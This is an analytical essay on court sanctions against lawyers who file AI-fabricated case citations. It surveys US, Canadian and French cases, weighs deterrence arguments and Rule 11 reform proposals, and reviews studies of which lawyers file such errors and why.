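Some judges have concluded that financial penalties are the wrong sanction. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal case in northern Alabama over prison conditions, three experienced lawyers from a national firm represented the defence. One of them, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT to two routine motions about evidence-gathering without checking them, against the firm's policy. A colleague checked the facts and grammar but not the citations, then signed and filed the motions. The third lawyer, who led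 the practice group, had skimmed one of the motions. Five citations were false, and the opposing lawyers noticed.

All three lawyers admitted the error. The firm arranged a check of 2,400 citations in 330 other filings, which found no more fabrications. Judge Manasco nonetheless found in July 2025 that each lawyer's conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". She wrote that reprimands and modest fines had not deterred lawyers from filing fabricated citations. Instead of fining the three, she publicly reprimanded them, disqualified them from the case, and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to give a copy of her decision to their clients and colleagues, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in all their current cases.

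In *Reasonable or Overreach* (2025), the retired judge Ralph Artigliere and the law professor William Hamilton say they think this went too far. They point out that the motions stated the law correctly apart from the citations, that the other side suffered little beyond the work of spotting the errors, and that two of the lawyers did not know anyone had used AI. They compare the case with *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case from May 2025 in which two firms had to pay about $31,000 for similar errors. The special master in *Lacey* accepted the lawyers' apologies, sanctioned none of them individually and did not name the ones responsible.

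Their argument about harm is not very persuasive, because Manasco was mainly trying to deter other lawyers, and the damage done in one case has little bearing on how severe a penalty that requires. Their argument about knowledge is better. Anyone who signs a motion is responsible for its contents, but two of the three lawyers did not know that the partner had used ChatGPT, and they received the same penalty as he did.

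In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, both sides cited cases that AI had invented. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026. The two out-of-state lawyers had used the AI tools, and she fined them $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from appearing in her district for two years. Their local colleagues, who had not reviewed the filings, each paid $1,000.

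### Suspension

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two California immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, for six months in June 2026. Unlicensed law graduates at their firm wrote the legal arguments in its briefs, and the two lawyers told the court they did not normally check the citations. The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) describes what followed in unusual detail.

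Sethi's opening brief for a family seeking asylum cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them. The government's answering brief did not mention the errors. Rounds discovered the two fake cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to correct them as "typographical errors" and proposed substituting two real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, neither of which supported the points in the brief.

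At the hearing, the judges asked Rounds whether AI had produced the errors. He said three times that nobody had used it, then conceded a few minutes later that it was possible. The judges looked at other briefs Sethi had filed. One cited the same "Eduardo" and another invented case, and a second cited three more invented cases. The two lawyers accepted that AI was the probable source only when the judges ordered them to explain.

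The judges held that Sethi had broken the rules by signing and filing the briefs, regardless of who or what had made up the citations. They wrote that the penalty was severe because of the false explanations he gave later, and that an honest admission in the first request for correction might have led to lesser sanctions. Each lawyer also had to pay $2,500 and give the order to his clients, to opposing lawyers and to the judges in his other cases. For two years, the lawyers must certify in their filings whether they used AI and that they checked the citations.

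A suspension of this kind applies only in the court that imposes it. Sethi and Rounds kept their California licences, though the court sent its order to the state bar. Even so, the suspension probably costs an immigration practice far more than $2,500, because the Ninth Circuit reviews asylum decisions from the whole region. In March 2026, in *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a federal judge in northern Alabama suspended a lawyer for three months. UIC Law Library reports that the judge also publicly reprimanded him, referred him to the bar, removed him and his firm from the case, and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 in fees.

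### Losing the case

A judge can also end the case by ruling against the side that filed the false citations, which lawyers call a terminating sanction. Couvrette's lost claims are one example. In New York, a federal judge imposed this sanction over AI-generated citations and later, in October 2026, ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. They had first tried to collect from him directly, but he gave them the "runaround", according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

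The Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition in 2026 after the plaintiffs twice cited cases that do not exist. The first citations were in supporting documents they had prepared with a program called LegalAI, and the court told them to resubmit. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports that they responded in less than 12 hours with a declaration that cited at least four more nonexistent cases.

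Much of the harm from a dismissal falls on the client. Clarke had evidence that Couvrette was partly responsible for the fake citations, but a client who knew nothing about them would lose just as much. Courts often avoid this by punishing the lawyer separately. The Ninth Circuit granted the asylum seekers' petition in November 2025, seven months before it suspended their lawyers. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, in the article carried by The Star, that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations "because they were right on the merits".

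### Bar referral and discipline

In March 2026, Nebraska's highest court struck a lawyer's brief in a divorce appeal, *Prososki v. Regan*, dismissed the appeal, and referred the lawyer to the state's Counsel for Discipline. The brief contained 20 problematic authorities. The court labelled four of them fictitious, and others were real cases with invented quotations or holdings. The lawyer denied using AI and said he had filed the wrong draft, but the judges did not believe him. In April, a local television station reported that he had been temporarily suspended.

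In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined Stephen Aarons, a Santa Fe lawyer, for his use of ChatGPT in appealing the murder conviction of a man serving a life sentence. Aarons had given the chatbot a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other material, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary". *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes a brief with testimony from witnesses who did not exist, apparently including statements about what the gunman had been wearing.

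The court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to the disciplinary board. It found that he lacked remorse and concern for his client. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake. The fine was the same as in *Mata*, a knee injury case, even though this case concerned a life sentence. The disciplinary board could add a much heavier penalty. A public defender has taken over the appeal.

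A referral only begins an investigation, but some have already ended in suspensions. The first came in November 2023, five months after *Mata*, when Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest on probation. Crabill had discovered before a hearing that his ChatGPT citations were wrong, said nothing, and then falsely blamed an intern. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that the California state bar's hearing department has suspended a lawyer for a year, with 30 days to serve, and that bar prosecutors have charged two others. Courts and regulators could impose heavy penalties from the start, and they have begun to do so more often.

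### Canada and France

The largest Canadian order is smaller than the largest American ones. In June 2026 the tribunal that disciplines Ontario's lawyers ordered Shahryar Mazaheri to pay C$31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, the profession's regulator. Mazaheri had been suspended since November 2024 and was representing himself. He had asked the tribunal to lift the suspension and exclude some of the regulator's evidence, and his filings cited non-existent cases and real ones unrelated to his argument.

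Tom Macintosh Zheng, a Toronto lawyer who tracks such cases, said in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) that the C$31,150 award was the Canadian record "by far". The previous record was C$17,550, from Alberta's Court of Appeal earlier that year. The Ontario award is only loosely comparable to a fine for fake citations, because it covers the regulator's costs for the motions as a whole and the tribunal treated the use of AI as an aggravating factor. A Toronto lawyer who admitted misleading a court about using AI now faces criminal contempt proceedings, which are potentially more serious.

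French judges have been far more lenient. As of March 2026, they had not sanctioned any lawyer for relying on hallucinated material, according to Morgan Lewis' *The risks of hallucinations and misuse of generative artificial intelligence* (2026). They had asked lawyers to verify their references and, at most, issued a warning.

### The typical penalty

The American cases that make the news are also unrepresentative. Vaquill AI (2026) counted the penalties for the 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer. The shares below are calculated from its counts.

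| Outcome recorded | Entries | Share of the 587 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional sanction | 116 | 20% |
| Any fine or fee award | 158 | 27% |
| Fine or fee award of $5,000 or more | 69 | 12% |

Among the 158 entries that list an amount of money, the median is $3,000. The median for all 587 entries would be zero, because most list no amount. The 158 amounts include fee awards, which tend to be larger than fines, so the median fine is probably no higher than $3,000. The highest amount is still the Couvrette total, about 37 times the median, followed by a set of Florida fee awards totaling $85,567.75. The New York order of October 2026 is well below both, and the $3,000 sanctions in the Delaware case equal the median.

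At least 313 of the 587 entries, or 53%, record neither a professional sanction nor a bill. This is a minimum because some lawyers received both. Some of the lawyers in these entries may still have faced consequences. Charlotin's list includes orders to explain a false citation, and a penalty may have followed later. A judge may also have struck a brief or ordered training, which burdens the lawyer but does not appear as a fine. But many entries record only a warning.

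An earlier tally of the whole database, which includes other countries and people without lawyers, gave similar results. In mid-January 2026, Daily Journal's *When AI gets lawyers in trouble* counted 806 cases, including at least 186 with monetary sanctions (23%) and 70 with referrals to regulators (9%).

Nearly all the American entries for lawyers date from 2025 and 2026, so the $3,000 median mostly reflects recent practice. It is lower than the $5,000 Castel imposed in *Mata*, although that sum covered two lawyers and their firm. Vaquill AI did not break the sums down by year, so the typical penalty may have risen during that period. Clearly, the largest penalties have grown and judges are willing to use more kinds of them.

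Penalties can differ widely within a single court. On November 12, 2025, Judge Michael Simon of Oregon's federal trial court considered a filing by the law firm Buchalter that cited one case he called "totally fake" and another that was "almost real". One of the firm's lawyers had taken the blame, and the firm had promised to educate its staff. Simon imposed no formal sanction, as ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports. A month later, in the same court, Clarke fined Brigandi and dismissed Couvrette's claims.

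## The view that punishment is too light, too uneven and too rare

Most of the American lawyers in Charlotin's database paid nothing, and the median payment among the rest was $3,000. The filings may therefore continue because the punishment is too small and too unlikely to make checking worth a lawyer's time. Rodriguez makes the fullest case for this view in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, and several judges have said much the same when raising a penalty.

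### Fifty decisions under Rule 11

Rodriguez collected 50 decisions in which a federal court considered penalising a lawyer under Rule 11 for hallucinated material. The first is *Mata*, from June 2023. Six date from 2024 and 43 from 2025, up to late November. Courts imposed sanctions under Rule 11 in 43 of the 50 cases, imposed them under a different power in two, and imposed none in the other five.

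The fines were small. His tables list 31, ranging from $250 to $7,500 with a median of $2,000, and some covered two or three lawyers. Ten of the 43 orders required lawyers to pay some of the other side's fees or costs, which often came to more than a fine.

Similar errors also led to different penalties. In each of these cases, which Rodriguez cites, a lawyer's filing contained three citations to nonexistent decisions.

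| Case | Federal trial court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States v. Cohen (March 2024) | Southern New York | No sanction |
| Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe (January 2025) | Central California | Warning |
| Hall v. Academy Charter School (August 2025) | Eastern New York | No sanction |
| Nora v. M & A Transport (August 2025) | Eastern Louisiana | $1,000, training, disciplinary referral |
| Oneto v. Watson (October 2025) | Northern California | $1,000, training, notice to client and state bar |
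| Cojom v. Roblen (November 2025) | Connecticut | $500 |

Some of this variation is justified. The lawyer in *Cohen* got the citations from his client and believed that another lawyer had found them, which the court considered extreme carelessness at most. Some of it comes from different legal standards among the circuits. When a judge acts without a motion from the other side, most federal appeals courts ask only whether the lawyer behaved reasonably. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits look for conduct "akin to contempt", a phrase from the official notes to the 1993 revision of the rule, and the Second Circuit requires bad faith. But *Cohen*, *Hall* and *Cojom* all come from the Second Circuit, and only the lawyer in *Cojom* had to pay.

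The penalties do not closely match the harm either. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, and the order relied on cases that do not exist. When the wife appealed, the lawyer filed a brief with eleven more invented or irrelevant citations. The appeals court fined him $2,500. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* received a much heavier penalty, although their five false citations misled nobody.

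From these decisions Rodriguez turns to deterrence theory. He assumes that a lawyer compares the costs and benefits of breaking a rule, and that three features of a punishment affect the comparison: its certainty, its severity and its "celerity", or speed. He takes the three from an article by Bidish Sarma on holding prosecutors accountable. He then proposes four changes to Rule 11 and its official guidance:

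- The committee that drafts the federal civil rules would spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output requires. At a minimum, the lawyer must confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and must review the argument itself.
- Judges acting on their own would apply the same test of reasonableness as when a party asks for sanctions, so bad faith would no longer be necessary anywhere.
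- The 21-day safe harbor would not cover non-existent authorities. A lawyer who withdrew a fake citation could still face a penalty, though the judge could take the withdrawal into account.
- Judges could award the other side's legal fees without a motion. A sanction would have to be "tailored" to what deters, where the present rule says "limited".

The first two changes would make punishment more certain once a court knows about a fabrication. The third would bring it sooner, and the fourth would make it heavier.

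The proposals are clear, but there is little evidence that they would work. Rodriguez infers from the growing number of cases that sanctions have failed, but the growth alone does not prove this. He also does not measure how lawyers respond to larger or more likely penalties. His sample makes punishment look more certain than it is, because he left out cases in which the judge only gave a warning. His draft also keeps the clause that excludes disputes over the exchange of evidence from Rule 11. Judge Manasco had to use her inherent power in *Johnson v. Dunn* because of that clause, and she would still have to under his draft.

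### HoosierVac

The most direct statement of this view in a court order comes from *Mid Central v. HoosierVac*, a benefit fund's suit against an Indiana company. In October 2024 the company's lawyer, Rafael Ramirez, filed a brief citing a decision called In re Cook County Treasurer. Magistrate Judge Mark Dinsmore could not find the decision and asked for the correct citation. Ramirez replied that he could not find it either, withdrew the citation and apologised "for the confusion". Dinsmore then checked Ramirez's other filings and found two more briefs that cited untraceable cases.

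At a hearing in January 2025, Ramirez admitted that he had drafted the briefs with generative AI. He had used it before for contracts and said he had not known that it could invent cases. The excerpts in the output looked credible, so he had not checked any of it. He had since taken courses on AI and was using products that their suppliers had assured him would not hallucinate.

In February 2025 Dinsmore recommended a penalty of $5,000 for each brief, or $15,000 in total. The *Report and Recommendation* of the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana lists earlier penalties of $2,000 to $5,000, including the one in *Mata*, and concludes that they "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". As evidence, Dinsmore pointed to Ramirez, who claimed not to know the risk even though other lawyers had already been penalized.

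Ramirez's ignorance shows that the earlier penalties had not reached him, but not that they were too small. If he had never heard that chatbots invent cases, he had probably never heard of the fines either, and a fine of $50,000 in *Mata* would have changed his behaviour only if it had brought the case to his attention.

Ramirez objected that the damage to his reputation made any sanction moot. The district judge rejected that argument in May 2025 but took the damage into account, along with Ramirez's efforts to educate himself and a referral to the state's disciplinary commission. The *Order on Report and Recommendation* reduced the penalty to $6,000. The order repeats Dinsmore's statement that earlier penalties had failed, but $6,000 for three briefs is $2,000 a brief, the bottom of the range of those earlier penalties.

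Some judges think their colleagues are making too much of an old kind of mistake. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told MIT Technology Review that there had been "an overreaction by a lot of judges". "Lawyers have been hallucinating well before AI," he said, in an interview that Artigliere and Hamilton quote. He compared failing to catch a model's error with failing to catch a first-year lawyer's.

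Dinsmore also saw AI-fabricated citations as a continuation of older mistakes, but courts had punished those too. He cited decisions from the 1980s in which judges sanctioned lawyers for failing to check whether their authorities were still good law. In one, from 1986, the lawyer had relied on a colleague's memorandum without checking the cases in it, much as lawyers now do with chatbots.

Artigliere and Hamilton also worry that harsh orders will discourage firms from using valuable tools. Dinsmore, who described himself as a longtime advocate of technology in legal practice, compared AI to a chain saw, useful but dangerous to anyone who does not understand it. There is little sign so far that penalties have deterred lawyers from using AI. In 8am's survey, the share of legal professionals using general-purpose AI at work more than doubled in the year to autumn 2025, as penalties rose. Individual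 firms may still have held back, which a profession-wide survey would not show.

### What it costs not to check

Small fines might fail to deter even lawyers who know the risk. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes $900 of a lawyer's time, an unchecked draft has a 30% chance of containing a fabrication, and a fabrication has a 20% chance of being caught and punished. The chance that skipping the check leads to punishment is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%.

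With a fine of $3,000, the expected cost of not checking is 0.06 × $3,000 = $180. A lawyer who cares only about money therefore saves $720 on average by filing the brief without checking it. The fine would have to be $900 / 0.06 = $15,000 for the expected cost of not checking to equal the $900 cost of checking.

The result depends heavily on the chance of being caught.

| Chance that a fabrication is caught and punished | Expected cost of a $3,000 fine | Fine needed to match the cost of checking |
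|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9 | $300,000 |
| 5% | $45 | $60,000 |
| 20% | $180 | $15,000 |
| 50% | $450 | $6,000 |
| 100% | $900 | $3,000 |

If courts caught and punished every fabrication, the current median fine would be enough to deter lawyers. If they caught and punished only 5%, the fine would have to exceed almost every penalty an American court has imposed for fabricated citations.

Even an estimate that 20% of fabrications are punished is probably too high. At most 47% of the lawyers in Charlotin's American entries received a professional sanction or a bill. If that share applied to everyone who is caught, courts would have to catch about 43% of all fabrications to punish 20%, and many go unnoticed.

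Better AI tools raise the fine needed to deter lawyers from filing unchecked briefs. If the chance of a fabrication in the draft fell from 30% to 5%, and the chance of being caught stayed at 20%, the fine would have to be $90,000. A lawyer whose tool is usually right has less to fear from any one unchecked brief, although courts may still see many briefs with fabricated citations.

One objection to fines this large is that they would be out of proportion to the harm. The rarer detection is, the more the few lawyers who are caught must pay to make up for those who are not. If the chance of being caught were 5%, a lawyer whose false citation caused the other side an hour of work would owe $60,000. Rule 11 allows a penalty large enough to deter other lawyers, so it does not strictly rule out such a fine, but few judges would be comfortable imposing one.

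Artigliere and Hamilton would have judges rate each case as high, medium or low on four points: the harm, each lawyer's culpability, how quickly and openly the lawyer corrected the error, and the need for deterrence. Only high ratings would justify removal from the case or a bar referral. They approve of *In re Martin*, a July 2025 bankruptcy case in which a lawyer accepted responsibility and withdrew the brief. The court imposed a $5,500 fine and sent him and a senior partner to a training course. Their scheme is fairer to the individual lawyer than a fine based on the odds of being caught. But on the assumed numbers, a $5,500 fine has an expected cost of only $330, so it would not deter a calculating lawyer on its own.

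The calculation leaves out the damage to a lawyer's reputation and licence. Suppose that one in ten of the lawyers whom courts punish loses six months of practice, and that this costs each of them $75,000. That raises the average penalty by $7,500 to $10,500, and the expected cost of not checking to $630. Another $4,500 in lost clients per punished lawyer, on average, would close the gap. Suspensions may well be rarer than one in ten, but a lawyer named in a published opinion can lose clients without being suspended.

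Lawyers also have reasons other than punishment to read the cases they cite. An invented case may take the place of a real one that would have won the lawsuit. Rodriguez points out that the Second Circuit had never decided whether a bankruptcy can pause the Montreal Convention's time limit, so Mata's lawyers lost the chance to make a credible argument. Once these other consequences are included, skipping the check may not be worth the risk even now. The calculation therefore supports a narrower claim than Rodriguez's, which is that fines of the usual size alone give lawyers little reason to check, and most of the deterrence has to come from the other consequences of being caught.

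### Who finds the fabrications, and what they gain

The chance of being caught depends mainly on the judge and the opposing lawyer, who receives the brief first and has to answer it. Yet in all 50 of Rodriguez's cases, the court opened the sanctions proceedings itself. In some of them, including *Mata* and *Johnson v. Dunn*, the opponent had spotted the errors, but pointing out errors in a reply is not a request for sanctions.

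Rodriguez explains the reluctance with two imaginary lawyers, Hal and Hillary. Hillary spends time establishing that the cases in Hal's brief do not exist. To recover the cost under Rule 11, she must first give Hal the safe harbor period to withdraw the citations. If he does, she gets nothing, and he can cite fake cases again in his next brief. She can instead tell the judge at once, but then she gives up her claim to fees.

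In *HoosierVac* the benefit fund asked Dinsmore to use the penalty to reimburse its lawyers, but he said Rule 11 did not let him because the fund had made no motion. Five months later, in the same situation, a federal judge in Michigan ordered a lawyer to pay $1,485 of the other side's costs, preferring that the money go to "the party most directly injured". So whether an opponent gets paid for finding a fabrication depends partly on the judge. Rodriguez's proposal to allow such awards everywhere seems to be his strongest, since it would make lawyers pay more for fabrications and give their opponents a financial reason to look for them.

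His proposal to remove the safe harbor is harder to assess. It would let Hillary go straight to the judge, but the waiting period gives Hal a reason to withdraw a false citation before a court has spent time on it. Without that period, he would have less to gain from withdrawing it.

California's courts have tied payment to detection more openly. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, decided in September 2025, the losing side in an employment dispute appealed, and the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in its opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had written drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the results through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them.

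The court ordered Mostafavi to pay it a $10,000 fine. It based the amount on penalties for frivolous appeals, which another California court had put at $6,000 to $12,500 in 2013, so it added nothing for the use of AI. The judges refused his opponents' request for legal fees, partly because the opponents had not said how much they had spent, and partly because they had apparently learned of the fabrications only from the court's show-cause order.

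The plaintiffs' opponent did better in a later California case. According to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *Quinteros v. Harbor Distrib., LLC* (2026), the trial court ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to pay $5,000 to the other side and $1,000 to the court for non-existent citations and fabricated quotations, and an appeals court upheld the order.

Other courts have rebuked lawyers who did not check their citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a long-running Minnesota landlord-tenant dispute, the tenant's lawyer, Frederic Knaak, asked the court to send the case to arbitration. He had given an AI program cases he had researched himself and expected a brief that cited them. The brief cited several cases that do not exist, and he filed it without checking it. Judge Laurie Miller discovered the fake citations when she looked up the key cases after the hearing.

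Miller then asked the landlord's lawyer, John Braun, why he had not noticed. Braun said he had not thought he needed to check, because he believed he had the winning argument. She called his failure troubling in Hennepin County District Court's November 2025 *Order on Rule 11 Sanctions and Referral to Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board*, and wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". Braun had cited no false cases, so she did not sanction him.

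Braun was right about the argument. Miller had already refused to send the case to arbitration because the agreement did not cover the dispute, and the tenant then paid the judgment. Checking Knaak's citations would have cost Braun's client money without any benefit. Judges want opposing lawyers to check citations for the sake of the courts, but a lawyer who is winning has no financial reason to do it.

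A court can give lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations by penalising them when they miss fakes. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other lawyer did not notice, and copied them into a proposed order that the trial judge adopted. Her client later appealed on that ground. The appeals court agreed that relying on fake cases was an error but held that he had forfeited the point, as ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the magazine that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". His concern applies to lawyers like Braun, but not really to the lawyer in the dog case, who had put the fake cases into a document of her own.

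In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the Mississippi fee dispute, neither side was checking its citations. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that Judge Aycock reviewed the briefs in November 2025 and could not find authorities that the two sides had cited. On December 10 the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi ordered all four lawyers to produce copies of the cases. The Star's *Lawyers barred for AI-generated citations to fake cases* (2026) reports that Aycock removed the lawyers and cancelled the trial.

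One of the four first argued that she had not violated Rule 11 because her statements of law were correct. She later dropped that defence but still stressed at the hearing that she had misrepresented no legal principle. Aycock answered that other courts had "squarely rejected" the idea that a correct proposition excuses a fake citation (quoted in EDRM's *Is it OK if “Actual Authorities” Support the “Bogus” Proposition Set Out in a Hallucinated Case?*, 2026). Mostafavi had tried a similar argument in *Noland*, and the judges replied that it was not their job to find authorities for him. The argument gives some reason for a lighter penalty, but it is a poor excuse for the filing because the judge has to do the research to find out that the proposition is correct.

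*Withers* also points to a weakness in relying on opponents to catch fabrications. A lawyer who does not check AI output in his own briefs is unlikely to check someone else's. As more lawyers work this way, opponents could become less likely to catch fabrications, and judges would have to find more of them alone. Software that checks citations automatically could reverse this if opponents use it.

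### Certainty and severity

The expected-cost calculation gives severity and certainty equal weight, but criminologists have generally found that they don't deter equally. Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the evidence for deterrence is much more consistent for certainty than for severity. The evidence is strongest for the chance of being caught, weaker for the chance of punishment after arrest, and weaker still for adding years to sentences that are already long.

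If the same holds for lawyers, some of Rodriguez's proposals are more promising than others. Dropping the bad-faith requirement would make punishment more likely only in cases where someone has already found the fabrication. Paying opponents who find fabrications could make discovery more likely. Larger fines without more detection would probably deter lawyers the least.

But most of the research concerns ordinary crime and prison, and it applies only partly to licensed professionals. The evidence that harsher punishment has weak effects comes largely from lengthening prison sentences that were already long. Courts that move from a warning to a $10,000 fine or a suspension are starting from a much lower level, where an increase may matter more. Detection may matter even more for lawyers than for other offenders. A lawyer signs the brief, so once someone finds the fabrication there is little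 doubt about who is responsible, and the discovery can damage a career before a judge chooses a penalty.

Speed, the third element in Rodriguez's theory, has received less study, and courts vary widely in how quickly they act. Miller sanctioned Knaak about three weeks after she identified the false citations, while Ramirez's final penalty came seven months after the brief that first raised suspicion. A quick order gives a lawyer less time to file more bad briefs, whether or not it deters anyone else.

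Another judge of Miller's court had recently fined a lawyer $5,000 for fake law in two briefs, but Miller fined Knaak $1,000 and wrote that a large sum would not "go much further in deterring him or others from making the same mistake". She also referred him to the state's disciplinary office and ordered him to give five presentations on the dangers of AI to lawyers or law students, though he could replace one presentation with a published article. If Knaak's account is true, he expected the program to cite the real cases he had given it, so he would not have thought that a larger fine for citing false ones applied to him.

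## The view that most offenders never weigh the risk

Knaak said he expected his program to cite real cases, and Ramirez said he had not known that AI could invent them. If they were telling the truth, neither man saw a risk when he filed. On one view, most lawyers who file fabricated citations are like them, which would explain why heavier penalties have not stopped the filings. The argument has three steps:

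1. A penalty deters only someone who sees that an act may lead to it and can choose to do otherwise.
2. Many of these lawyers do not see the risk. They don't know that AI tools invent cases, don't suspect the output in front of them, or think someone else has checked it.
3. A larger penalty would therefore not have changed what they did.

The earlier calculation of the cost of not checking assumed that the lawyer knows the odds. With a 30% chance of a fabrication in the draft and a 20% chance of punishment for it, a $15,000 fine was enough to justify a $900 check. But lawyers act on the odds they believe in. For a lawyer who thinks that one draft in a thousand contains a fabrication, the fine would have to be $900 / (0.001 × 0.2) = $4.5 million. If he thinks there is no chance of one, no fine is large enough. If news of other cases raised his estimate to 10%, a $45,000 fine would be enough,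 so telling lawyers about the danger may achieve more than raising the fine.

### Which lawyers file the false citations

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford study from October 2025, Pfefferkorn took the American cases involving lawyers or paralegals from Charlotin's database. She removed a duplicate and two cases that turned out to involve pro se litigants, which left 114 cases decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. She read the orders to establish which side had filed the errors and which firm its lawyers worked for, then looked up each firm's size. She had to guess whether some lawyers practised alone. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices.

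| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 8.5% |
| Government office | 2 | 1.6% |

The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 64 cases (56%) and the defendant's in 35 (31%). The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcies and family disputes. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. Lawyers used ChatGPT in 18 of those, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five and Microsoft's Copilot in four, and some used more than one.

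These figures do not show that lawyers in small firms are more likely to file false citations, because Pfefferkorn had no data on who files briefs in general. If firms with 25 lawyers or fewer write 90% of all briefs, their 90% share of the errors is what one would expect. If they write 60%, each of their briefs is six times as likely to appear in her sample as a brief from a larger firm. The same problem affects the results on plaintiffs and on ChatGPT, which may lead the list because more lawyers use it.

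Pfefferkorn thinks that overworked lawyers with too little support turn to AI for help, and that in many of the cases the lawyer did not understand that the tools make mistakes. Her numbers are equally consistent with other explanations. A lawyer who practises alone has no colleague to warn him about AI or to check his citations. Distinguishing ignorance from lack of time requires looking at what the lawyers said.

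### What lawyers told the courts

In September 2025, the news site 404 Media collected lawyers' explanations in *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. Its reporters started from Charlotin's database, which then had just over 410 cases, and obtained court records from dozens in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised. They also contacted sanctioned lawyers directly, but few replied. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants.

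Some lawyers pleaded ignorance. Mostafavi, the lawyer in *Noland*, told the California appeals court he had not known that generative AI often makes up sources. A lawyer in South Carolina, who had used Copilot, blamed "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology". Of those two causes, a fine could have affected the haste.

Others described illness, grief or a deadline. A lawyer in Indiana had three days to file a brief, gave the job to a paralegal and did not have time to review the draft carefully. A lawyer in New York said her husband's recent death had affected her concentration and she had not checked the citations in a clerk's draft. In Michigan, lawyers said that their internet connection failed shortly before midnight while they were preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits, and that their usual verification had lapsed.

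Many of these accounts are sympathetic, but they give the argument little support. A lawyer who says he had no time to check admits he knew he should. His case better fits the view that checking takes too much time.

Cases in which a lawyer delegated the work are harder to classify. A Florida lawyer with no experience of appeals took one on for free and hired a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief. He read the brief but not the cases it cited, and said he had not realised that it contained AI-generated material. A Texas lawyer said his law clerk had used AI without telling him. If their accounts are true, neither lawyer could have weighed the risk of using AI. But both knew they had not read the cases, and human assistants also get citations wrong, so both could have weighed the risk of filing without checking.

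Adding lawyers to a case does not necessarily help, since each may assume another has done the checking. In a trademark case described by the federal trial court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a local lawyer signed a New York colleague's brief without reading the case law. The judge's staff found at least eight false citations in it. When the judge demanded an explanation, the New York lawyer fired a new lawyer in her office who had worked on the brief. FindLaw describes a Kansas patent case, *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com*, in which the plaintiff had five lawyers when AI errors reached the court.

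The argument is more convincing when lawyers use AI only to polish a finished draft, because they may not expect the program to change the citations. In a case over Amazon's supplement labels, lawyers used an AI tool to "harmonize" drafts of a brief, and it introduced a false citation. *Anatomy Of A Citation Hallucination* (Riley, 2026) reports that a fifth-year associate at the law firm Boies Schiller missed the false citation when checking the brief.

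A lawyer in Washington, DC, gave a more complicated explanation, which 404 Media quotes. He had taken citations from a Lexis AI product without double-checking them, despite its warning. He had then edited the brief with the writing programs Grammarly and ProWritingAid, and said he was unaware that quotations had been added. Data Privacy and Security Insider describes what appears to be the same case, in which Judge Amit Mehta found errors in every citation and ordered the lawyer to pay sanctions.

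AI-generated citations can also enter a filing through an ordinary web search. A senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a November 2026 Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution. People who find a case this way may not think they are using AI.

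Some lawyers say they filed the wrong draft, as the Nebraska lawyer in *Prososki* did. He told the judges that the draft came from a computer that later malfunctioned, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Uploading the wrong file would not explain how invented cases got into any draft of his brief.

All these explanations are self-serving to some degree. Courts often must find bad faith before they can punish a lawyer severely, so a lawyer facing sanctions has a strong reason to say he did not know. Jim Calloway, writing in Legal Tech Monitor's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (2025), thinks judges are tiring of the excuses, which he compares to those he used to hear from parents who had not paid child support. 404 Media's sample also leaves out lawyers who offered no formal explanation, who may have known more.

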